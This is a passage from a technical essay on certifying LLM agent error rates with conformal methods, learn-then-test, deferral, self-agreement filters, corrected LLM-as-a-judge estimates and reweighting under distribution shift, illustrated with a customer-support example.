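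Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. For each threshold, the hypothesis is that the true error rate is above α. The p-value is the chance of seeing so few errors if the rate were exactly α:

$$p=\sum_{j=0}^{w}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^{j}(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

A threshold passes if its p-value is small enough. Any correction that limits the chance of even one false pass to δ then gives

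$$P\big(R(\theta)\le\alpha \text{ for every } \theta \text{ that passes}\big)\ge 1-\delta.$$

The company may therefore pick any passing threshold, even after looking at the results. For α = 10%, the p-value is 0.006 when at least nine runs must agree and 0.040 when at least eight must agree. Only the first is below the Bonferroni-corrected cutoff of 0.01, so the agent can answer when at least nine runs agree. This happened on 120 of the 200 tickets.

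A different correction, fixed-sequence testing, does better here. The company starts at the strictest threshold, tests each one in turn at the full 5% level, and stops at the first failure. It can issue a false certificate only if the first threshold in the sequence with a true error rate above 10% passes its test. The chance of that is at most 5%, and if that threshold fails, the company tests no further thresholds. In the example, the thresholds of ten, nine and eight pass and seven fails, so the agent can answer 145 of the 200 tickets. The company must choose this correction beforehand, because picking whichever correction gives the better result would again invalidate the guarantee.

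The sequence can also end too early. With a 10% target, a threshold needs at least 29 answered calibration tickets to pass, even if every answer is right. If all ten runs had agreed on only 20 tickets, the procedure would have stopped immediately. In their experiment, Angelopoulos and his co-authors leave out thresholds with fewer than 25 answered cases.

Geifman and El-Yaniv instead search for the threshold by repeated halving, and divide δ by the number of steps, which would be eight for 200 tickets. On a standard set of small photos, they certified an error rate of at most 1% with 99.9% confidence while answering about 78% of the images. The error rate on separate test images was 0.92%. However, their proof treats the threshold at each step as fixed, even though it depends on the errors at the previous step. Using a list of thresholds chosen in advance avoids this gap.

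The learn-then-test method can also tune several settings at once, such as the threshold and the number of runs. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) certifies two thresholds together for judge models, so that the system evaluates uncertain cases a second way before abstaining on them.

### Guarantees that hold on average

In *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues extend conformal prediction to other kinds of loss. Each input has a loss between 0 and B, which must never increase as the threshold gets stricter. If $\hat{R}_n(\theta)$ is the average loss on the n calibration inputs, the method picks

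$$\hat\theta=\inf\left\{\theta:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R_n(\theta)+\frac{B}{n+1}\le\alpha\right\},$$

and the expected loss on a new input is then at most α. The term B/(n + 1) assumes the worst about the new input. The chosen threshold is therefore at least as strict as the one the company would pick if it knew all n + 1 losses. That threshold would keep their average at or below α, and by exchangeability the new input is equally likely to be any one of them.

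The company could set the loss to 1 if the agent sends a wrong reply, and to 0 if it sends a right one or defers. The condition becomes (w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. For a target of 5%, the threshold of eight passes (9/201 = 4.5%) and the threshold of seven fails (15/201 = 7.5%).

Like the reliability level, this guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. It limits wrong replies as a share of all tickets, including deferred ones, so an agent that answered only 5% of tickets and got every one wrong would still meet the 5% target.

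The method cannot directly limit the error rate among answered tickets, because that rate can rise as the threshold gets stricter. If a stricter threshold defers ten more tickets that would have been answered correctly, the same number of errors remains among fewer answers.

Suppose the signal is useless, and the agent is wrong on 12% of the tickets it answers at every threshold. With a 10% target, the company should defer every ticket. But the error rate observed on the calibration set will often fall below 10% at some threshold by luck, and the company would then send replies that are wrong 12% of the time. Averaging over calibration sets cannot help, because the error rate is 12% whenever the agent answers at all. With the learn-then-test method, the company would make this mistake for at most 5% of calibration sets.

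In *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, Angelopoulos (2026) gives an average guarantee with a correction β that depends on how much the chosen threshold moves when one calibration case is removed. In a test with 1,000 calibration images, the estimated correction was only 0.6 percentage points. He estimates the correction by resampling the data and does not prove that the estimate is large enough.

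Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, show that the effect on the error rate among answered inputs can be larger. If r is the share of inputs answered, a correction of β guarantees only that this error rate is at most α + β/r. A β of 0.6 percentage points adds one point if the agent answers 60% of inputs, but 12 points if it answers 5%. They also construct an example in which choosing the most permissive threshold that passes on the calibration data pushes the error rate above the target. Their remedy is to certify one safe threshold using separate labels, then allow only limited loosening from it.

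| Method | Rate that it limits | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Selection with guaranteed risk (Geifman and El-Yaniv) | errors among answered inputs | with stated confidence |
| Learn-then-test | errors among answered inputs, or another chosen rate | with stated confidence |
| Conformal risk control | wrong answers among all inputs, in the example above | on average |

For a certificate about the replies that customers receive, the company should use learn-then-test with a few thresholds.

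### How much the agent has to defer

Even a perfect signal cannot avoid deferral if the agent's overall error rate μ is above the target. Suppose the agent answers a share p of inputs. Errors among these make up at most αp of all inputs, and errors among the rest at most 1 − p, so μ ≤ αp + (1 − p). Rearranging gives

$$1-p\ \ge\ \frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) recommends checking, before any calibration, the minimum share of inputs a model must defer to meet its error target. A model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24% at finding names in text, so it would have to defer at least 15.6% of inputs to meet a 10% target. A smaller model with an error rate of 42% would have to defer at least 35.6%.

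The company's agent is wrong on about 15% of tickets, so it must defer at least 5.6% of them to reach a 10% error rate on the rest. With the threshold of eight, it defers 27.5%, partly because the bound leaves a margin for chance and partly because agreement doesn't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. The agent had answered 33 of the 55 deferred tickets correctly, so staff would spend most of their time on these tickets redoing correct answers.

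Deferral rules often defer on questions the model would have answered correctly. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) tested several rules with eleven models on multiple-choice questions about popular misconceptions. One rule deferred about 100 questions per model, but the models would have been wrong on only 31.3% of them if they had answered with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

### Agreement as a filter for agents

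In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, a workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Mehta (2026) tested agreement between repeated runs of agents that use tools. Four models answered 200 questions from HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. The agents could search for documents, retrieve them and submit an answer. Each model ran ten times per question, for 8,000 runs in total. Mehta then simulated answering only when three runs all agreed. The table gives percentages.

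| Model | Single run correct | Correct when three runs agree | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5 | 87.8 | 61.8 |
| GPT-5 | 79.6 | 88.1 | 55.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6 | 87.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 73.4 | 64.7 |

For three of the models, the rule raised accuracy to between 87% and 88% while answering 54% to 62% of the questions. A majority vote over three runs raised accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes this small gain to early wrong searches, which can send the agent down the same wrong path in most runs, so voting corrects few errors.

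The abstract reports the 87–88% without mentioning Gemini, whose accuracy barely improved. Gemini's three runs agreed more often than any other model's, but the answers they agreed on were the least accurate. A company without labels could not have detected this problem from agreement alone.

Mehta describes the lack of a calibration set as a practical advantage, because the filter did about as well as one with a calibrated threshold. But he needed the correct answers to find this out. His theorem shows only that observed agreement is close to the agreement unlimited runs would give, and with three runs the margin is 78 percentage points. The accuracy that could be certified is lower than the table suggests. GPT-5 got about 97 of its roughly 110 answered questions right, so the 95% lower bound on its accuracy among answered questions is about 82%.

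Agreement still predicted failures better than the agent's stated confidence did. On 100 questions, agreement had an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.74 for three models, while stated confidence was close to chance. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, likewise found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps the agent had taken.

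### Errors that pass the filter

An agreement filter cannot remove mistakes that the agent makes on every run, such as the outdated 30-day return limit. In the example, two of the 90 unanimous answers were wrong, and the threshold cannot be raised above unanimity to catch them. If such errors make up 3% of all tickets and the agent is unanimous on half, then 6% of its answers will be wrong even if it answers only the unanimous tickets.

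*Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) describes a HotpotQA question about the university where a singing group began. The correct answer was Indiana University, but all five responses stated that the documents did not contain the answer. A filter based on agreement would have accepted that reply as reliable.

In Mehta's study, between 5.5% and 10% of questions had a majority answer that was marked wrong even though the agent took at most two different sequences of actions in ten runs. Some of these answers may have been right, since Mehta found that about 30% of such cases on the hardest questions were correct answers in a different wording, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul".

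Repeated errors count as wrong in the calibration set, so they don't invalidate the certificate. But they make the certified rate worse or force the company to defer every input.

The certified rate is also an average over all answered tickets, so replies to tickets that barely pass the threshold can be less reliable than it suggests. With the threshold of eight, the company can certify an error rate of at most 10%. But the table implies that on the 25 tickets where exactly eight runs agreed, four answers were wrong, or 16%. The unanimous answers bring the average down. Certifying groups of tickets separately helps here too, but each group needs enough answered calibration tickets.

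### A bound based on similar cases

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds*, try to get closer to the individual case. Three language models discuss a multiple-choice question for up to four rounds. After each round, the system summarises the discussion in two numbers: the models' average confidence in the leading answer, and its lead over the runner-up. It then looks up the k most similar calibration cases and computes

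$$L_t=\max_{k}\left[\hat q_{t,k}-b_{t,k}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(T|\mathcal K|/\delta)}{2k}}\right].$$

Here $\hat q_{t,k}$ is the share of those cases in which the leading answer was correct, and $b_{t,k}$ allows for differences between those cases and the new one. The last term allows for chance. In it, T is the maximum number of rounds and $|\mathcal K|$ is the number of values of k that the system tries. The system acts as soon as $L_t$ reaches 1 − α, and defers to a person if $L_t$ has not reached that level by the last round.

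The user sets a limit β on the share of all questions on which the system acts wrongly. This limit has three parts, β = δ + α + ε, where ε allows for information lost in reducing the discussion to two numbers. If the system acts on a share p of the questions, its error rate on those questions is at most α + ε + δ/p.

Unlike the learn-then-test guarantee, this one requires assumptions about how the agent errs. Both the allowance $b_{t,k}$ and ε, which the experiments set to 2%, must be large enough. Wang and colleagues state these conditions and provide checks, but passing the checks does not prove that the conditions hold. Rules of this kind can also fail when other agents influence the answer in ways not covered by the calibration cases.

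On the benchmarks where the system acted, it answered up to 84% of questions and was right on up to 96% of the questions it answered. It used 9% to 12% of its error budget, but this is weak evidence of safety because the budget was set by searching for a value at which the system would use at most 10% of it.

The budgets also had to be large. The system used at most 512 similar cases (k = 512), and at that number the allowance for chance is 7.6 percentage points. Adding 3 points for δ and 2 for ε gives 12.6, so the system can never act on a budget below 12.6%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the final answer was wrong only about 5% of the time, so a system that always acted would have met any budget of 12.6% or more.

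The company has too few labels for this method. With 200 calibration tickets, it could use only k = 128. Even if all 128 similar cases were correct, the lower bound would be at most 84.7%. With the same 200 tickets, the company can use the simple threshold of eight to certify at least 90% accuracy among the answered tickets, but only as an average.

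## Using a judge model on the unlabelled inputs

Every bound so far would be tighter with more labels, and a judge model's verdicts cost much less than those of staff. Mouzouni estimates that having GPT-4.1 judge about 1,600 answers costs at most $3.88. The company could therefore have a judge model mark all its new replies and use its staff to measure the judge's errors.

Suppose 2,100 new tickets arrive. The company picks 100 at random for staff to check, and the judge marks the replies to all 2,100. The judge passes 90% of the 2,000 replies that staff have not checked. Of the 100 that staff have checked, the judge passes 91 and staff pass 84. They disagree on nine replies, so the judge must have passed eight that staff rejected and rejected one that staff passed.

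| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pass | 83 | 1 | 84 |
| Staff reject | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

This judge is too lenient, so its 90% overstates the agent's success rate. A raw pass rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge that passes 90% of right answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones. Its pass rate is too high for any agent with an accuracy below 75% and too low for any agent above that. It also shrinks differences between agents, so two that are 10 points apart in accuracy appear only 6 points apart.

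### Subtracting the judge's bias

The simplest correction measures the judge's average error on the 100 labelled replies and removes it from the pass rate on the other 2,000. If J is 1 when the judge passes a reply and H is 1 when staff pass it, the estimate is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}J_i+\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}(H_j-J_j).$$

Here N = 2,000 and n = 100. Of the 100 labelled replies, the judge passed seven more than staff did, so the estimate is 90% − 7% = 83%. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this method in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. On average it gives the right answer however bad the judge is, as long as the labelled tickets are a random draw from the same pool. The company should also settle the judge's prompt before looking at the staff's verdicts on those 100 tickets, or the judge will agree with staff more often on them than it would on the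 rest.

The variance of the estimate has one part for each sample:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat\theta)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(J)}{N}+\frac{\operatorname{Var}(H-J)}{n}.$$

In the example, Var(J) is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and Var(H − J) is 0.09 − 0.07² = 0.0851. The standard error, which is the square root of the total variance, is 3.0 percentage points. With the human labels alone, the estimate would be 84% and the standard error 3.7 points. Reaching 3.0 points without a judge would take about 150 labels, so using the judge saves the company about 50 checks.

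Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 labelled replies. Having the judge mark 20,000 more replies would lower the standard error only from 3.0 to 2.9 points.

A poor judge can make the estimate worse. If staff and judge had disagreed on 21 replies instead of nine, with the same difference of seven in their totals, the standard error would have been 4.6 points. A tuned version of the method prevents this by giving the judge a weight λ:

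$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}H_j+\lambda\left(\frac1N\sum_{\text{unlabelled}}J_i-\frac1n\sum_{\text{labelled}}J_j\right).$$

Setting λ = 1 gives the estimate above, and setting λ = 0 uses only the human labels. The weight that minimises the variance is the covariance of H and J divided by (1 + n/N)Var(J), which is about 0.76 here. It gives an estimate of 83.2%, which is as precise as an estimate from about 159 human labels alone. With this weight, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone, but the company has to estimate the weight from the same 100 labels.

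### Correcting by the judge's error rates

An older method, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, uses the judge's two error rates separately. Let q₁ be the share of right replies that the judge passes and q₀ the share of wrong replies that it rejects. If the agent's true success rate is θ, the judge's pass rate is

$$p=q_1\theta+(1-q_0)(1-\theta),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \theta=\frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

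The company's judge passed 83 of 84 right replies and rejected 8 of 16 wrong ones, so q₁ is 98.8% and q₀ is 50%. The estimate is 0.40/0.488, or about 82%. Lee and colleagues' formula gives a standard error of 5.2 points, which is larger than it would be without the judge. This is mainly because the estimate of q₀ comes from only 16 wrong replies, and dividing by 0.488 then roughly doubles the error.

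*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with large samples, correcting by the judge's error rates always has a higher variance than subtracting its bias, unless the judge is perfect. It also shows that the tuned version of bias subtraction has the lowest variance possible when the judge's only verdicts are "right" and "wrong". In simulations with a judge that was right only 60% of the time, correcting by error rates gave intervals about ten times as wide as the tuned version.

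Lee and colleagues recommend the error-rate method anyway, because it can correct for a difference in the agent's success rate between the labelled and unlabelled tickets. Suppose the 100 labelled tickets are old, and the agent's success rate has since fallen from 84% to 70%. If the judge's error rates are unchanged, it will pass about 84% of the new replies. Subtracting seven points gives 77%, which is far too high, while the error-rate formula gives 70%. But the judge's error rates may well have changed too, for instance if the new tickets are harder to check. If the company draws its labelled tickets at random from the new ones, it doesn't need this correction and should use the tuned version.

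They also work out when correcting a judge's verdicts by its error rates beats using human labels alone, assuming unlimited judge verdicts and a large calibration set. A judge that is right on 90% of good replies and 90% of bad ones helps only if the agent's success rate is between about 17% and 83%. A judge that is right less than about 85% of the time never helps. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another benchmark of replies to instructions.

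### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove a limit on what any such correction can achieve. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones, then no unbiased estimate can make a random sample of labels worth more than

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

times its actual size, no matter how many replies the judge marks. In the company's example ρ² is 0.39, so its 100 labels can never be worth more than about 164.

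They then show that ρ² is at most one half if the judge agrees with the true verdicts no more often than the agent is right, so using the judge is at most as useful as doubling the number of labels. Suppose the agent is right on 90% of tickets and the judge is right about 90% of its replies. The judge makes as many mistakes as the agent, so its rejections are a poor guide to the agent's failures. If the judge passes wrong replies as often as it rejects right ones, 100 labels with the judge are as useful as about 125 without it. In the best case, the judge catches every wrong reply but rejects an equal number of right ones, and 100 labels are as useful as 180.

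A high agreement rate does not guarantee that a judge will reduce the number of labels needed. For this agent, a judge that passed a random 90% of replies without reading them would agree with staff 82% of the time and have the right pass rate on average, but it would save no labels.

The company's judge agrees with staff on 91% of replies and the agent is right on 84%, so the factor-of-two limit does not apply. A more general limit covers judges that make fewer mistakes than the agent. Here the judge makes 9 mistakes per 100 replies and the agent makes 16, so the labels could be worth up to 3.6 times their number. The actual maximum is only 1.64 because the judge misses half of the wrong replies.

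Dorner and colleagues measured the factor by which a judge could reduce the number of labels needed on MMLU and on MT-Bench, where experts compared chatbot replies. When the judge gave right-or-wrong verdicts, the factor stayed below two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama2-7b. Letting the judge report a probability instead helped a little, but the factor was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Earlier studies that they cite rarely found gains of more than 50%.

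These models are old, but the limit depends on how the judge compares with the agent, so it does not loosen as both improve. The limit matters less for tasks where checking an answer is much easier than producing it. For example, a judge that looks up a customer's order and the current return policy could be far more accurate about a support reply than the agent that wrote it.

The limit also assumes that everything the company knows about the judge's errors comes from its own 100 labels. If it knew both error rates exactly, the standard error in the example would fall from 3.0 to 1.4 points, as if it had about 700 labels. It could try to learn them from labels collected for other agents, but a judge may make different errors on different agents' replies. For example, suppose two agents are right on every yes/no question that the judge gets right, and one of them is also right on more of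 the questions that the judge gets wrong. The judge marks those extra right answers as wrong, so the better agent gets the lower score. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore recommends comparing q₀ + q₁ − 1 between agents before using one set of labels for both, and treating a clear difference as a strong warning against doing so.

Other recent methods also gain precision by assuming something about the judge. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's rates of true and false passes into a constrained maximum-likelihood estimate. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) tests whether a success rate is above some reference value. At each step, the method trains a predictor on newly labelled cases, applies it to unlabelled ones, and compares the predictions with those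 from data simulated at the reference value. The comparison gives an e-value, so the user can stop labelling whenever the evidence is strong enough. The test often needs less data than prediction-powered inference, even when the predictions are poor. But when it tests a success rate, it is valid only if the judge behaves on right and wrong replies exactly as it does in the simulated data. Otherwise, false positives can become more frequent.

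### From an estimate to a lower bound

The corrected 83% is still an estimate. The usual shortcut for a 95% lower bound is to subtract 1.645 standard errors, which gives 78.1%. The human labels alone give almost the same bound, 78.0%, because the judge made the estimate more precise but also lowered it by a point. On average over many samples, the judge would raise the bound by about one point.

Both figures rely on the normal approximation, so they are probably too high. The exact binomial lower bound for 84 out of 100 is 76.7%. An exact bound can also use the judge, which passed a reply that staff rejected on 8 of 100 tickets. The exact upper bound for that share is 14.0%, and subtracting it from the judge's pass rate of 90% leaves 76.0%. Allowing for chance in the 90% would lower this further. With 100 labels and this judge, the company is better off certifying from the human verdicts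 and using the judge only for its best estimate.

Tests on real data show that corrected intervals can be reliable but still wide. Chen and colleagues used human votes from Chatbot Arena on three pairs of models, kept 10% of the votes as labels (41 to 49 per pair), and had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge the rest. Intervals from the raw judge scores were meant to contain the true win rate 90% of the time, but their actual coverage ranged from zero to nearly 100%. The tuned method came close to 90% in every case, with intervals 27 to 30 points wide. Correcting by error rates gave intervals 76 to 96 points wide, so wide that they are almost uninformative. An ordinary interval from the 41 to 49 labelled votes alone would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak brought no visible benefit.

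With GPT-4.1-mini as judge, Lee and colleagues' 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95% to 99% of the time for six older models. The intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

Some papers on judge uncertainty certify something other than the agent's success rate. For example, *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around the score of a single reply, such as 3 to 5 on a rating scale, with a target coverage of 90%. This can help the company decide which replies a person should read. The method needs the judge's internal probabilities.

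### The claim that 19 labels beat a judge

Mouzouni argues that conformal calibration is more accurate than a judge once 1/(n + 1) is smaller than the judge's bias. For a bias of five percentage points, this gives n = 19. In the conclusion, he describes this figure as enough for "typical judge bias".

This comparison is between different kinds of error. A judge with a five-point bias that marks thousands of replies will be off by about five points, whereas the 1/(n + 1) figure holds only on average over calibration sets. If the agent's true accuracy is 90%, the share of correct answers among 19 tickets has a standard error of √(0.09/19), or 6.9 points. Dividing by 20 instead of 19 also makes the reliability level 4.5 points too low on average, so it is typically off by about 8 points in total. Mouzouni's theorem includes sampling error for the judge but not for the calibration set.

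For this agent, 36 labels bring the standard error of the plain share down to five points, and 42 make the reliability level as accurate as the judge. The difference grows quickly for better judges. To match a judge with a one-point bias, Mouzouni's formula requires 99 labels, while reducing the sampling error to one point takes 900.

He is right that a judge's bias does not shrink as it marks more replies, and that nobody can measure it without labels. But the company needs only a random sample of labels to correct the bias, so he is wrong to call it "irreducible". With 100 labels, the company can do better than with either the uncorrected judge or the labels alone.

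### Comparisons on five benchmarks

Mouzouni also tests the method against a judge. GPT-4.1 judged the first reply to each test question, and the paper compares the resulting "judge accuracy" with the coverage of the prediction sets. The table also shows how often the first reply was correct. All figures are percentages, with GPT-4.1 as the agent.

| Benchmark | First reply correct | "Judge accuracy" | Coverage |
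|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 96.6 | 96.6 | 97.6 |
| BigBench | 75.2 | 73.6 | 79.2 |
| GSM8K | 93.6 | 98.6 | 95.6 |
| MMLU | 78.8 | 96.2 | 83.8 |
| HumanEval | 64.6 | 91.5 | 70.7 |

Mouzouni considers conformal prediction the winner on TruthfulQA and BigBench, and the judge the winner on GSM8K and MMLU. He attributes the judge's wins to the unambiguous answers in those two benchmarks. He leaves out HumanEval because the judge could not run the programs.

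However, "judge accuracy" seems to be the share of replies that the judge passed, not how often its verdicts were right. Mouzouni attributes the 91.5% on HumanEval to the judge approving well-formed but incorrect programs, which would raise a pass rate but lower accuracy. On TruthfulQA, the judge's figure equals the share of correct first replies, as one would expect of a pass rate when the same model also decides which replies are correct.

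If so, the results mean nearly the opposite. A good judge's pass rate should be close to the true success rate. On BigBench, where Mouzouni reports the method's largest advantage, the judge's pass rate was within two points of the true rate. On MMLU, which he counts as a win for the judge, it was 17 points too high. GPT-4.1 was both the agent and the judge there. It got 106 of the 500 first replies wrong but rejected only 19 replies in total, so it accepted at least 87 of its own wrong replies.

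Repeating the judge's verdict changed little. On BigBench, the judge's figure was 73.6% with one call per reply and 72.8% with a majority vote over 20. More calls cannot fix a biased judge in general, and Mouzouni takes the remaining 6.4-point gap between the judge's figure and coverage as evidence of this. The gap is weak evidence, though, because it amounts to eight questions out of 125. Coverage also counts questions on which only the second answer was correct, so higher coverage does not make an evaluation more accurate.

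### When the judge also makes the calibration labels

If the company skipped the human checks and let the judge label the calibration set as well, it would have 2,000 labels instead of 100, and 1,800 of them would be passes. The exact lower bound would be 88.8%, which is higher than the best estimate of the agent's success rate, about 83%. More judge labels would bring the bound closer to 90% and make the error harder to notice.

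The certificate would still be valid for the rate at which this judge passes replies, because the tickets are exchangeable and the judge applies the same standard to all of them. Turning it into a claim about correct replies requires knowing how often the judge is wrong. The judge's errors can go unnoticed, as on the return-policy ticket, where a judge that reads the outdated help page will approve the agent's outdated answer every time. Mouzouni's reliability level of 96.8% on TruthfulQA has the same weakness, because GPT-4.1 supplied the labels.

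A few human labels do not solve the problem if a model supplies the rest. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of agents that improve themselves, human experts scored 15 of 54 code directories. A model calibrated against those experts labelled the other 39, so most of the reported agreement is between a judge and another model. The paper calls this a real weakness. If the company had only 15 staff verdicts, its estimate of the judge's seven-point bias would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, too large to tell whether the judge was biased at all.

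The human labels also have to include rejections. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Auditing LLM Evaluation via Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, note that reviewers often confirm good outputs and leave doubtful ones unmarked. From 84 approved replies, the company could estimate how often its judge rejects right answers, but not how often it passes wrong ones, so neither correction would work. Their method, which they apply to comparisons between two replies, reverses the judge's preference when the embedding of that preference is too different from those of preferences people have confirmed. They prove that it works with enough data if good preferences point in a similar direction in the embedding space and mistaken ones do not. The company could not check that condition on its own tickets without recorded rejections.

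## When the inputs or the agent change after calibration

The company's certificate covers the 5,000 tickets from which the company drew its sample of 100, and the agent as it was that week. A month later, customers write about different things, the vendor has replaced the model, and a second agent passes notes to the first. The company has new tickets and replies but no new labels. Whether the old certificate still holds depends on what changed, and the company often can't tell from the tickets and replies alone.

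### One set of data, two error rates

Suppose every ticket is a refund request, and the correct answer is yes or no. The agent follows a crude rule of answering yes if the customer mentions damage and no otherwise. Staff have checked 1,000 old tickets.

| Old tickets | Refund due | No refund due | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage mentioned | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Damage not mentioned | 50 | 350 | 400 |

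The agent wrongly approved 150 refunds and wrongly refused 50, so its error rate was 20%. Of the next 1,000 tickets, only 360 mention damage, and nobody has labelled any of them.

Perhaps the mix of tickets has changed, but a refund is still due on 75% of the tickets that mention damage and 12.5% of the rest. Statisticians call this *covariate shift*. The agent then makes 90 + 80 = 170 errors, and its error rate has fallen to 17%.

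Or perhaps fewer customers are owed a refund, but customers in each group write as they did before. This is *label shift*. In the old data, 90% of customers who were owed a refund mentioned damage, and so did 30% of the others. These rates produce 360 mentions only if 100 of the 1,000 customers are owed a refund. The agent then wrongly refuses 10 refunds and wrongly approves 270, so its error rate rises to 28%.

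The company sees the same tickets and the same replies in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar example, with two bell curves in place of the mentions of damage, to show that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both kinds of shift. They write that the two error rates differ for every classifier, but this is slightly too strong. If 80% of customers who were owed a refund and 20% of the others had mentioned damage, the agent's error rate would have been 20% in either case. The impossibility result still holds, because it requires only one classifier whose two error rates differ.

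A real change may be neither covariate shift nor label shift. If the company has rewritten its refund policy, any error rate from 0% to 100% is consistent with the new tickets. To narrow this down, the company has to know something about why the tickets changed. A new product range might produce something close to covariate shift, and better packaging might produce something close to label shift.

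### Reweighting the calibration tickets

If only the mix of inputs has changed, the company can correct for it by counting some calibration tickets more than others. The weight of a ticket x is

$$w(x)=\frac{\text{share of tickets like } x \text{ among the new ones}}{\text{share of tickets like } x \text{ among the old ones}}.$$

Under covariate shift, tickets in the refund example that mention damage get a weight of 0.36/0.60 = 0.6 and the others get 0.64/0.40 = 1.6, so the 200 old errors count as 150 × 0.6 + 50 × 1.6 = 170. Under label shift, the weights depend on the correct answer instead. They are 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 for "refund due" and 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 for "no refund due", so the same 200 errors count as 50 × 0.2 + 150 × 1.8 = 280. Angelopoulos and colleagues cover both kinds of shift in their textbook, but the user has to decide which one applies.

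Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, extended conformal prediction in this way. In the ordinary method, each of the n calibration scores counts for 1/(n + 1), and the remaining 1/(n + 1) stands for the new input, whose score the method treats as infinite. In the weighted method, calibration input i counts for

$$p_i=\frac{w(x_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}w(x_j)+w(x)},$$

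where x is the new input. The remaining share, w(x) divided by the same sum, again goes to an infinite score. The cut-off is the smallest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α. If the weights are right, coverage on the new inputs is at least 1 − α on average.

In the earlier calibration set, the agent got 76 of 80 routine tickets and 12 of 20 hard ones correct. If half of the new tickets are hard, routine tickets get a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and hard ones 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The weighted accuracy is (76 × 0.625 + 12 × 2.5)/100 = 77.5%, down from 88% without weights. Adding the new ticket's weight to the denominator gives a weighted reliability level of 77.0% for a routine ticket and 75.6% for a hard one. These levels differ only because the imaginary failure has more weight when the new ticket is hard, so they are not the accuracies for the two kinds of ticket.

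Reweighting also makes the sample less informative. Tibshirani and colleagues use a rule of thumb for the effective sample size,

$$\hat n=\frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2},$$

which gives 64 here, so the company's 100 labels are worth about 64. The loss matters more for a certificate than for an estimate. The simplest valid lower bound computes an exact bound for each kind of ticket, allows each half of the 5% error, and averages the two. This gives about 62%, far below the estimate of 77.5%, because only 20 of the labelled tickets are hard.

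With two groups and thousands of new tickets, the weights are easy to estimate. They are harder to estimate for free text because nearly every ticket is unique. Tibshirani and colleagues suggest training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, which requires no labels. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of being new, the input's weight is p̂/(1 − p̂), so an old ticket rated 80% likely to be new gets a weight of 4.

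They tested this on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, with five input variables and a target coverage of 90%. After they shifted the inputs, the ordinary method covered only 82.2% of cases. The true weights brought coverage to 90.8% and the estimated weights to 91.0%. But they created the shift with a formula that logistic regression, one of their two classifiers, fits exactly. The other classifier, a random forest, sometimes gave a 100% probability that an input was new, which would have made the weight infinite, so they capped its probabilities at 99%.

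A cap of 99% still allows a weight of 99. If one of the company's 100 tickets had that weight and the others had a weight of 1, the effective sample size would be about four. With text, which has far more than five dimensions, a new product name or a changed email footer can easily make a classifier this certain. Tibshirani and colleagues acknowledge that such weights are hard to estimate when inputs have many dimensions, and they suggest looking for a simpler variable that drives the change. For example, if only the mix of product categories has shifted, the company can weight by category and ignore the text, as long as it is confident that tickets within each category are otherwise the same as before.

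Reweighting the calibration set can't account for a kind of ticket that is missing from it. If the company starts selling insurance, its old tickets contain no evidence about how well the agent answers insurance questions.

### Estimating accuracy from a confidence threshold

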